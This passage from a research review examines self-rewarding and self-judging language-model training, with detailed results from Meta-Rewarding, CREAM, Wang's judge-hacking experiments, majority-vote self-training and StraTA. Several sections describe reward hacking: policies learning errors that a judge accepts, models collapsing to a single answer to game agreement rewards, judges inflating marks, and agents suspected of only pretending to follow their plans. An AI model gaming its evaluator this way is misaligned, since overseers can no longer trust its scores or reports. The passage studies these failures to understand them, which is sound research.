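| Starting model, with judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 | 9.9% | 1,092 characters |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 0.331 | 15.4% | 1,552 characters |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 0.349 | 20.4% | 2,552 characters |

A third round raised the win rate to 23.0%, a gain about half as large as the previous round's, and Yuan and colleagues expect no improvement from further rounds.

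Judging accuracy rose by 3.0 points over the first two rounds, although the model received no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had become better at following instructions in general. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of this small gain could be chance, but all five of their measures of judging were higher after round 2 than at the start.

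Which step helped most depends on the measure. The human-based judging examples raised judging accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 for self-training, but self-training raised rank correlation more, by 0.070 compared with 0.026. Another measure, Kendall's correlation, is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Without ties, an accuracy of 81.7% would give a Kendall correlation of about 0.63, but Yuan and colleagues report 0.324. The way they counted ties and averaged over prompts may explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, the mismatch is a reason not to compare the 81.7% with accuracies from other studies.

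The wording of the judging prompt affected accuracy more than any of the training did. When Yuan and colleagues described the five marks as separate levels of quality instead of points to add up, the judging accuracy of the model fine-tuned only on answers fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

### Better answers or longer ones?

GPT-4 clearly preferred the later models. In a test on 256 prompts, it chose the round 1 model's answer 55.5% of the time and the starting model's 11.7% of the time, and the rest were ties. When it compared rounds 1 and 2, it chose the round 2 model's answer 47.7% of the time and the round 1 model's 12.5% of the time.

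Over the same two rounds, the answers became 2.3 times as long. In the bias audits, judges favoured an answer more than people did when it was at least twice as long as the other, so some of the rise in win rate is probably due to length. In Kim and colleagues' self-labelling experiment on the same benchmark, correcting for length cut the gain by more than half. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to their results.

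People also preferred the later models, so GPT-4's preferences can't be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues themselves compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote each one, and the advantage over the model fine-tuned only on answers grew with each round. But people may also prefer longer answers, so this check doesn't separate length from quality.

The model showed no such improvement on tests with known answers. Between the starting model and round 2, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It was unchanged on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of the knowledge it already has. They attribute the weak results in mathematics and reasoning partly to the training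 prompts, few of which required either skill.

### Judging the judgements

Self-rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge, so any improvement in judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds training for the judge. The same model writes answers, scores them, and then acts as a *meta-judge*, comparing its own judgements to decide which is more accurate.

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times. The average was the answer's final score.

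To keep answers from getting longer, the method picks the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how wide these groups are. If the best score is 4.8, the worst is 3.8 and the setting is 0.4, answers scoring 4.4 or more count as high and those scoring 4.2 or less count as low.

Training the judge takes four further steps:

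1. For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose 11 marks vary most, since the judge is least certain there.
2. The meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer in pairs, in both orders. If the judgement shown first wins 75% of the time, a win in first position gets a weight of 0.25 and a win in second position 0.75.
3. An Elo calculation, like the one that rates chess players, turns the wins into a score for each judgement.
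4. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgements become a DPO pair, unless the winner is too long.

The table compares this method with self-rewarding, using the same length control for both. The win rates are length-corrected rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Agreement is with human rankings on Open Assistant.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
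|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Both methods improved the answers considerably, and average length stayed close to 2,000 characters. This is better evidence for self-judgement than the original self-rewarding results, because length can't explain the gains. But GPT-4 Turbo was again the evaluator, so the gains may still partly reflect its preferences.

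The evidence for the meta-judge itself is weaker. Meta-rewarding led self-rewarding by 0.6 points after round 3 and 4.0 after round 4, although the researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The judge's agreement with people rose to 66.6% after round 2, then fell back almost exactly to its starting level.

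The paper stresses that the judge came to agree more with GPT-4 about answers from the original Llama model. On pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, agreement rose from 51.5% at the start to 57.4% after round 4. But this test had only 170 pairs, and the original Llama model had already scored 56.0% before any of this training.

The meta-judge also developed biases that affected the judge's training. When two judgements gave different marks, it initially preferred the one with the higher mark 63% of the time, but after one round of training this rose to 98%. DPO therefore taught the judge to give higher marks, and the judge's average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The meta-judge's position bias grew too. When two judgements gave the same mark, how often it preferred the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%.

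According to the paper, these biases limited the method. Five marks were too few to separate answers of similar quality, so ties were common, and the drift towards the maximum made the remaining differences harder to see. The judge partly got around the coarse scale by giving marks such as 4.75, although its instructions allowed only whole numbers. Position bias prevented further improvement in round 3, and the judge improved little at assessing answers it had not written.

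### Keeping the loop stable

A frozen judge prevents this kind of drift, but freezing may not be necessary if the judge is good at the start. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared a frozen judge with a changing one using Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on judging examples made from human preferences. With the frozen judge, the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 20.3% to 44.9%. When the policy judged with its current weights, the win rate reached 42.4%. A difference of 2.5 points on 805 questions could be chance, so letting the judge change did little or no harm here. Zhu and colleagues' model also judged with its current weights, and it deteriorated badly when they made its labels less accurate.

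Lee, Kim and colleagues also trained a judge on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from GPT-4. Over repeated rounds of self-training, the policy's answers kept improving, though by less each round, and its judging did not deteriorate. Even after self-training, the policy's win rate rose from 80.0% to 88.4% when it chose the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which may have made the judge look more useful than it was. Song and colleagues, whose judges had no special training, found instead that the benefit of selection runs out within two or three rounds.

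*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the effect of doubtful labels. It scores each answer by how much training has raised the answer's log-probability since the start, rather than by having the judge read it. Kim and colleagues used the same implied reward. Wang and colleagues chose it because asking models of about 7 billion parameters for marks made them worse from the first round.

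In each round, the current model and the previous one rank the same five answers to each prompt. If the models agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs, Kendall's correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method rescales this to a *consistency rate* C between 0 and 1, here (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8, and averages C over all prompts. The loss for a pair is C times the DPO loss plus (1 − C) times the DPO loss with winner and loser swapped.

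This is the soft-preference loss from online self-preferring, with C in place of the judge's preference strength. But C is the same for every pair in a round, so an obvious choice and a near tie get the same target. If the two models disagree on most pairs, C falls below 0.5 and training favours the answer the current model ranked lowest.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters. Before preference training, Llama 3 averaged 80.2% accuracy on five benchmarks of reasoning, science and mathematics, and Llama 2 averaged 49.4%. "Fixed softening" replaces the measured C with a hand-tuned constant. The last row uses an external reward model and the benchmarks' correct answers.

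| Source of the labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Self-rewarding with fixed softening | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Self-rewarding with measured consistency | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model and correct answers | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

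Plain self-rewarding made Llama 2 much worse in the second round. Softening the labels prevented this, but using measured consistency to decide how much to soften them added little, since a constant amount recovered almost all of the loss. Measuring consistency helped Llama 3 more, beating the constant by 2.1 points.

Accurate labels helped Llama 2 far more than stable ones. It gained 10 points with external labels and about 1 point with the best version of self-rewarding. Wang and colleagues found that even with their method, the judge ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly. For Llama 3, the best self-rewarding version ended with a higher score than the version trained on external labels, partly because the latter lost 4.8 points on GSM8K in the second round.

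Consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy. A model can be consistent because it makes the same mistakes in every round, or because training has barely changed it. With CREAM, the consistency of Llama 3's rankings rose from 0.73 to 0.92, which could mean that the judge had become reliable or that its judgments had merely stopped changing. Wang and colleagues prove that the basic training loop converges, but it could still converge on wrong answers.

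Self-rewarding is weak in mathematics, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge the individual steps of a solution. This should make the labels more specific, since training would no longer reject sound steps because the same solution contains a faulty one.

### Comparing gains with a model that never trained

A model may appear to improve between rounds only because the measurements vary. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect by testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as their trained models. Any change in the untrained copy's scores had to come from the measurement, so these scores, called a *measured null*, show how much change to expect when training has had no effect.

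Xu, Yan and colleagues ran the untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, generating one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to learn and forget between runs: on the second, it got 6 problems right that it had got wrong on the first, and 9 wrong that it had got right. The researchers had set it to choose the most probable token every time, which should have given identical answers, but most of the changes came from the server handling many requests at once. When they sampled 128 answers per problem and checked whether the model usually got it right, they found no false gains and one false loss.

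Chance can make a model appear to have learned to solve new problems. A common test counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. When the untrained model was compared with itself, it passed this test on 7 of 25 difficult problems. Requiring two correct answers removes those seven, because the model solved each only once, but over 110 such comparisons the stricter test still gave false gains on 5.8% of the problems.

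Xu, Yan and colleagues then pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher. When they held out each evaluation in turn, the test produced no false gains.

They used it to compare three kinds of self-training with training on answers from a stronger model. Of 22 competition problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, the self-trained models improved on 0 to 2, while models trained on the stronger model's answers improved on 8 to 11. The self-trained models all selected answers by majority vote or by checking them against the known answer, rather than by reading and judging them, so the result doesn't directly show what self-judgement can achieve. The experiment also covered only three rounds and one model.

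Yuan and colleagues' earlier study allows a similar check. They compared the starting model with one fine-tuned only on answers, which is an approximate null comparison because both models learned to answer from the same data. GPT-4 preferred the first on 30.5% of prompts and the second on 30.9%, so random variation can't explain the later result of 55.5% to 11.7%. But this null doesn't control for length. A fairer test would be to instruct the starting model to write answers as long as those from round 2.

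Repeated training runs are also necessary. When Xu, Yan and colleagues trained on majority votes three times with different random seeds, accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Their test had only 60 problems, so results on larger benchmarks should vary less. Even so, the half-point gain for Llama 3 from plain self-rewarding is too small to count as an improvement, and the meta-judge's 4-point lead needs to be confirmed with more runs. Llama 2's 9-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

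An average gain can also hide losses on individual problems. One of Xu, Yan and colleagues' self-trained models gained 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but it usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before training. The typical number for untrained copies was 8. Similarly, the declines in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that a self-rewarding model may lose earlier abilities even as its win rate rises.

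### Does judging improve along with answering?

Learning to answer seems to help a model judge, but only up to a point. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a model on judging examples alone, and it judged 66.5% of human-labelled pairs correctly. Accuracy rose to 68.3% when the training also included good answers. Adding more answers, from a later stage of the same dataset, raised the win rate of the model's own answers from 5.8% to 20.3%, but its judging accuracy fell to 67.8%.

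Learning to judge does little to improve a model's answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on judging examples, the quality of its answers did not change. On UltraFeedback, Lee, Kim and colleagues had the model judge by separate principles such as honesty and helpfulness. This raised judging accuracy from 80.5% to 81.6% but cut the policy's win rate from 67.4% to 59.3%. When they also trained the model on written reasons, accuracy rose to 84.0% and the policy regained most of its lost win rate.

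Larger models tend to be better at both judging and answering, as Song and colleagues also found. When Lee, Kim and colleagues applied their full training to models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the larger model had higher judging accuracy (72.1% versus 67.8%) and a higher win rate (24.0% versus 20.3%). But this link across models doesn't mean that improving one skill during training will improve the other. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the win rate rose by 14 points while agreement with people ended unchanged.

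The labels can become more accurate even as the policy fails. In one reinforcement learning run by Xu, Yan and colleagues, the majority vote used as the reward went from 77.9% to 85.1% correct between two updates. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

A developer therefore has to test the judge separately after each round, preferably on the policy's latest answers. The meta-rewarding paper suggests that its judge agreed less with people in later rounds because the policy's answers had become less like the human-written answers in the test. If so, the judge may have kept improving on the answers it had to label, but confirming this would require new human labels for those answers.

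## Reinforcement learning against a judge: approval and accuracy compared

A policy trained on a fixed list of pairs can only learn the judge's mistakes that are in the list. In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers at every step and becomes more likely to write whatever the judge approves of. If a few early answers contain a kind of error that the judge accepts, training can make that error common.

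Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 36% contain an obvious error and 4% contain an error hidden in fluent text. The judge scores correct answers 0.8, obvious errors 0 and hidden errors 1. On pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it is right 90% of the time, because only a tenth of the wrong answers have hidden errors. In the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score, and then normalizes. If β is 0.2, 84% of the answers are correct after training, and the average score rises from 0.52 to 0.82. If β is 0.05, the policy can move further from its starting point. The average score rises to 0.96, but only 22% of the answers are correct.

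Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can track accuracy separately from the judge's approval. Zhai and colleagues reported that online self-preferring avoided this kind of over-optimisation, but they measured quality with other models, which may share the judge's weaknesses.

### Twelve combinations of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on GSM8K against frozen judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang gave each judge a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward was based on the gap between the judge's logits for "Yes"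 and "No".

Wang trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes eight answers to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. Wang used eight problems per step for 150 to 250 steps, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

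None of the 12 combinations raised average held-out accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The table lists each policy's judges by AUC before training. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Approval is the share of held-out answers that the judge accepts, using a threshold that 80% of the correct answers in a separate sample initially passed.

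The last column shows how deeply the policy exploited the judge. It is the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest rise possible. If a judge accepts 22% of wrong answers at first and 54% later, the depth is 32/78, or 0.41.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Approval, start to step 150 | Accuracy, start to step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.37 |
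| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.98 |
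| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | not recorded | 0.61 to 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.697 | 0.65 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.43 | 0.97 |

To test whether the judges caused the failure to improve, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on the correct answers. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the procedure could improve this policy when the reward was accurate. The 0.5B policy's accuracy rose by only 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence about the judge. However, training with three of the judges reduced its accuracy to 0.11 or less, which didn't happen when the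 reward was based on the correct answers.

The policies seemed to do much better on the training problems, where accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang examined four of these and found that the policies had mostly become less random. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's random samples were correct 23 percentage points more often on held-out problems. When the policy always chose the most probable token, as in the accuracy figures above, its accuracy rose only 3.5 points, which could be chance. It had learned to give its most probable answer more often, and training on the correct answers had the same effect at first. Researchers who measure only random samples could mistake this for a new ability.

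### A judge of the policy's own size and family

The 1.5B policy with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as its judge comes closest to self-judgement. The two models are the same size, belong to the same family and solved almost the same share of the held-out problems (61% and 60.5%). However, their later training differed and the judge stayed frozen, so the policy was not strictly judging itself.

This judge had the lowest AUC of the 12, at 0.677. At the threshold where it accepted 80% of correct answers, it also accepted 55.5% of wrong ones. The policy's accuracy rose from 0.61 to about 0.65 at step 40, the largest gain in any combination. By step 150, accuracy had fallen to 0.43 while approval had risen from 0.78 to 0.99. At least 56% of the policy's answers were then both wrong and accepted (0.99 − 0.43), compared with at least 17% before training.

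The exploitation began before accuracy fell. The depth passed 0.5 at about step 21, after roughly 1,300 answers, while accuracy was still rising. Someone who watched only accuracy during the first 40 steps would have thought the training was working.

An AI agent classified 20 of the accepted wrong answers from this combination. They looked like ordinary solutions, but 12 had the wrong plan, six had an arithmetic slip and two misread the problem. The policy did not find a trick phrase that made the judge output "Yes". A preference for length can't explain the result either, because accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones across the first 11 combinations that Wang ran. Even the 7B Qwen judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

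A different judge might have caught many of these errors. Wang showed Llama-3.2 3B the wrong answers that the judge in this combination had accepted, and it was no more likely to accept them than the policy's original errors. It was somewhat more likely to accept errors that the two larger Qwen judges had accepted. An outside judge may therefore help most when the policy has learned to exploit a poor judge's particular weaknesses.

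### Why a better judge was harder to exploit

Depth and AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Depth already accounts for how many wrong answers each judge accepted at the start, so the correlation isn't simply due to weak judges having been lenient all along.

GRPO probably explains part of it, since it rewards an answer for beating the others in its group. A wrong answer outscores a correct one about 13% of the time when the judge's AUC is 0.873 and 32% of the time when it is 0.677, so the weaker judge produces many more updates that favour an error. Once correct answers become rare, some groups contain none, and the policy learns only which wrong answers the judge scores highest. A better judge delays this by keeping correct answers common.

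AUC doesn't fully explain the differences in depth. Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 0.6B had almost the same AUC with the 1.5B policy, but the depth was 0.80 for one and 0.98 for the other. Among the 7B and 8B judges of the 0.5B policy, depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2. AUC is measured on answers the policy wrote before training, and two judges that do equally well on those may differ on the answers it learns to write.

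Wang also looked for a measurement that would predict the depth better than AUC. The most promising candidate, chosen using eight combinations, did no better than AUC on three new judges. AUC put the three in the right order, but a random ordering would be right one time in six.

The gap in ability between judge and policy does not seem to determine how fast exploitation happens. The 3B Qwen judge has about six times as many parameters as the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge has about five times as many as the 1.5B policy. If the gap determined the speed, exploitation should have taken at least as long with the 3B judge. But the policy trained with the 3B judge reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the policy trained with the 7B judge.

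A second planned comparison gave the same result, but Wang does not consider the question settled. Across all 12 combinations, neither AUC nor the gap clearly correlated with speed. AUC and the gap are also hard to separate, because Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's starting accuracy, and there were only two policies. The one judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3 0.6B, solved nearly as many problems as the policy, so the experiment barely tested a judge weaker than its policy. A frozen self-judge would become weaker than its policy if training improved the policy.

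The study is a preprint by one author and covers one benchmark, with two to four runs per combination and only two for the combination closest to self-judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and Wang checked the results. Wang fixed the plans for each stage in advance, but analysed held-out accuracy only after seeing results. The drop from 0.61 to 0.43 is about five times the sampling error on 200 problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

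It is less clear whether other judges would fail in the same way. These judges were small, gave a verdict without reasoning first and read one answer at a time. Singh and colleagues found that stronger models choose better when they compare two answers directly. Training also had no penalty on the policy's movement, which made exploitation easier. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a frozen judge with inaccurate labels did little further damage after the first round, but Wang's results show that a policy can still learn to make errors that a frozen judge accepts.

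### Agreement as the reward

A model can also reward itself without judging its answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each problem, then gave each solution a reward of 1 if it reached the most common final answer and 0 if it didn't. If 14 solutions are correct and the other 18 reach many different wrong answers, all 32 rewards are correct. If 12 solutions share one wrong answer and only eight are correct, training makes that wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

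The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on recent mathematics competitions. On two of the sets, MATH and older problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), training on majority-vote answers roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy and did about as well as training on the correct answers. The evaluation averaged accuracy over 32 random samples per problem, so part of the gain may come from the reduction in randomness that Wang found.

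On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training on the correct answers for the first few hundred steps. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on correct answers, and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

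A model that gives the same answer to every problem gets the highest possible reward, because its answers always agree. At first, the easiest way to increase agreement is to solve more problems correctly. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, giving one answer to everything eventually becomes easier than learning to solve them. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the problems led to the same collapse, and the larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

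Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- Stopping early worked because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find that point.
- Taking the majority answers from the starting model and keeping them fixed made training stable, with similar accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Choosing the problems by how often the model agreed with itself worked as well as choosing them by its true success rate.

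Fixed labels from the starting model offer more protection than a frozen judge that reads new answers. Each problem has one accepted answer, so a new kind of wrong solution can't earn a reward by looking convincing. Some labels may be wrong, but training the policy doesn't add to those errors. A frozen judge, however, has to assess text unlike any its developers tested it on.

A less encouraging possibility is that the easy problems worked because the model soon agreed with itself on about 90% of its answers, which left it little to learn from. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, subtracting the group's average leaves zero, and the policy stops changing. The same thing happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of one competition. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high.

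### The self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the errors of such rewards grow because training reinforces a mistake more strongly the more confident the model is in it. If 50% of a model's solutions share a wrong answer and 20% are correct, majority voting rewards the 50% and fails to reward the 20%, so 70% of the solutions get the wrong reward. If training then raises the share with that wrong answer to 90% and cuts the correct share to 5%, 95% of the rewards are wrong.

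The researchers measured the size of the reward errors, whether they favoured accepting or rejecting answers, and how closely the reward followed the policy's own confidence. To test these separately, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with correct rewards that they deliberately corrupted. More errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same total error, rewarding bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones, because it pushed the policy towards mistakes instead of just weakening useful updates.

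In real self-rewarding runs, the errors grew and shifted towards accepting wrong answers, much as the judge's scores rose in the meta-rewarding experiment. Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with several kinds of reward. The table shows results averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
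|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Training against the judge gave by far the worst results, and accuracy fell on all six benchmarks. The researchers group this reward with methods in which a policy rewards itself, so it is close to the arrangement this line of research hopes to use. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model specialised in mathematics, so it may be poor at following judging instructions. The result shows that having a model read and judge answers can work much worse than counting votes, but not that this holds for a model trained to judge.

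Training on the correct answers raised average accuracy by 13.2 points, but raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts (last column) by only 0.7 points. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. All the self-generated rewards in the table reduced the chance of success in eight attempts, and Song and colleagues saw a similar loss in models trained on answers they had accepted themselves.

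Tan and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble of two copies of the policy, trained on different parts of the data so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Each copy writes eight solutions per problem, and the reward depends on their combined votes and on how confident the copies are. Suppose 60% of the solutions give the most common answer, 30% give another, and the method sets the confidence to 0.6. The reward then gives a weight of 0.6 to being the most common answer and 0.4 to the answer's share of the votes. The most common answer gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the other gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so a correct answer in the minority still receives some reward. The method also trains on fewer of the majority's solutions when confidence is low, and merges the two copies into one model at the end.

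The ensemble finished 2.2 points above the best rival that trained without the correct answers and 1.4 points below training with them. It can't remove mistakes that both copies inherited from the same starting model. When their combined majority was wrong, the average error in the reward was 50.5%, down from 65.5% when the method used every solution. The ensemble also depends on comparing final answers, so it has no obvious equivalent for essays or advice.

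### Self-judgement beside a verified outcome

Self-judgement held up better in *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where it supplied only part of the reward. The study trained Qwen2.5 models as agents that act step by step in simulated environments, such as a household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The agent first writes a plan and then tries to follow it. At the end, the environment checks whether the agent succeeded and gives a reward of up to 1.

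This outcome doesn't show which actions were useful, so the agent rereads the episode and flags actions that neither helped nor followed the plan. Each flagged action's reward is reduced by 0.1. The current policy is the judge, so the judge changes during training, but the judgements earn no reward. Training lasted 150 steps.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same actions as the agent in 200 episodes. The agent agreed with it on 72.6% of actions before training and 90.1% after 50 steps. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 62% of actions at first and 31% later, and this change in the mix of actions could have inflated the second figure. But agreement rose on both kinds of action. The agent flagged 89% of the actions GPT-5.5 flagged, up from 74%, and passed about 91% of the others, up from 70%.

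Judging may still have been easier at step 50, because episodes had shortened from 13 actions to 10 on average and a competent agent's few mistakes may be easier to spot. Testing both versions of the judge on the same episodes would settle this. GPT-5.5 may also make some of the same errors as the agent. In a separate audit, it checked 400 episodes for cases where the agent only pretended to follow its plan. It found no confirmed cases, but flagged 1.5% in ALFWorld and 3% in WebShop as suspected cases.

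Better judging didn't always improve performance much. For a 3-billion-parameter agent that already used varied plans, adding self-judgement raised success from 87.9% to 88.6% in ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 73.4% in WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Training length, starting accuracy and outside truth

Longer training gives a policy more time to find wrong answers that are accepted, but the number of steps is a poor way to compare these experiments. In Wang's closest case to self-judgement, the policy was heavily exploiting the judge after about 1,300 answers. Majority voting on DAPO peaked only after more than 200,000 answers (at least 400 steps with 512 answers each). Shafayat and colleagues used a lower learning rate and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have slowed the decline. The rewards also differ. A judge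 may accept a single convincing but wrong solution, whereas majority voting rewards a wrong answer only when it is common.

StraTA trained on 76,800 episodes without a similar collapse, so training length can't be the only cause. Starting accuracy can't explain the difference either, because neither judge was strong at the start (72.6% agreement and an AUC of 0.677, though these are different measures). The 7B Qwen judge started with an AUC of 0.873, yet the 1.5B policy trained on its verdicts ended no better than it began. High starting accuracy seems to limit the damage but doesn't guarantee improvement.

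The clearest difference is that StraTA's environment checked every outcome. An agent that learned to win its own approval without completing its task would lose much more outcome reward than it gained by avoiding the penalty. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also concludes that self-improvement is strongest where outside checks are strongest. But StraTA's judge also had an easier job, since it only had to find wasted actions, not decide whether the task was complete.

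Giving self-judgement a small weight doesn't always keep its influence small. If every attempt in a group fails, all the outcome rewards are zero, and only the penalties differ. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales these differences to the same size however small the penalty is. If an agent flags a fifth of the actions, the flagged ones get an advantage of −2 and the rest +0.5, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01. Self-judgement therefore has the most influence on tasks the policy can't yet do, where its judgements may be least reliable.

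Xue and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight while keeping the outcome reward. With a penalty of 1.0, as large as the reward for success, WebShop success fell to 61.8%, below the 64.6% without any self-judgement. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.01 gave 73.4% and 73.3%. In ALFWorld, however, the smallest penalty gave 84.5%, worse than no penalty, so differences of a few points may reflect variation between training runs.

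## Self-judgement in developers' own training reports

Developers of large models also train them on model judgements, mostly for tasks such as conversation and creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Outsiders know only what the developers choose to publish, and Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey of self-improvement that developers disclose the least about the most advanced systems. The published reports do describe which tasks a model judges and which other signals the developers combine with its judgements.

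### Anthropic: principles in place of labels

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In the first stage, this model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, criticised its answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then replaces the recommendation with a warning that breaking in invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

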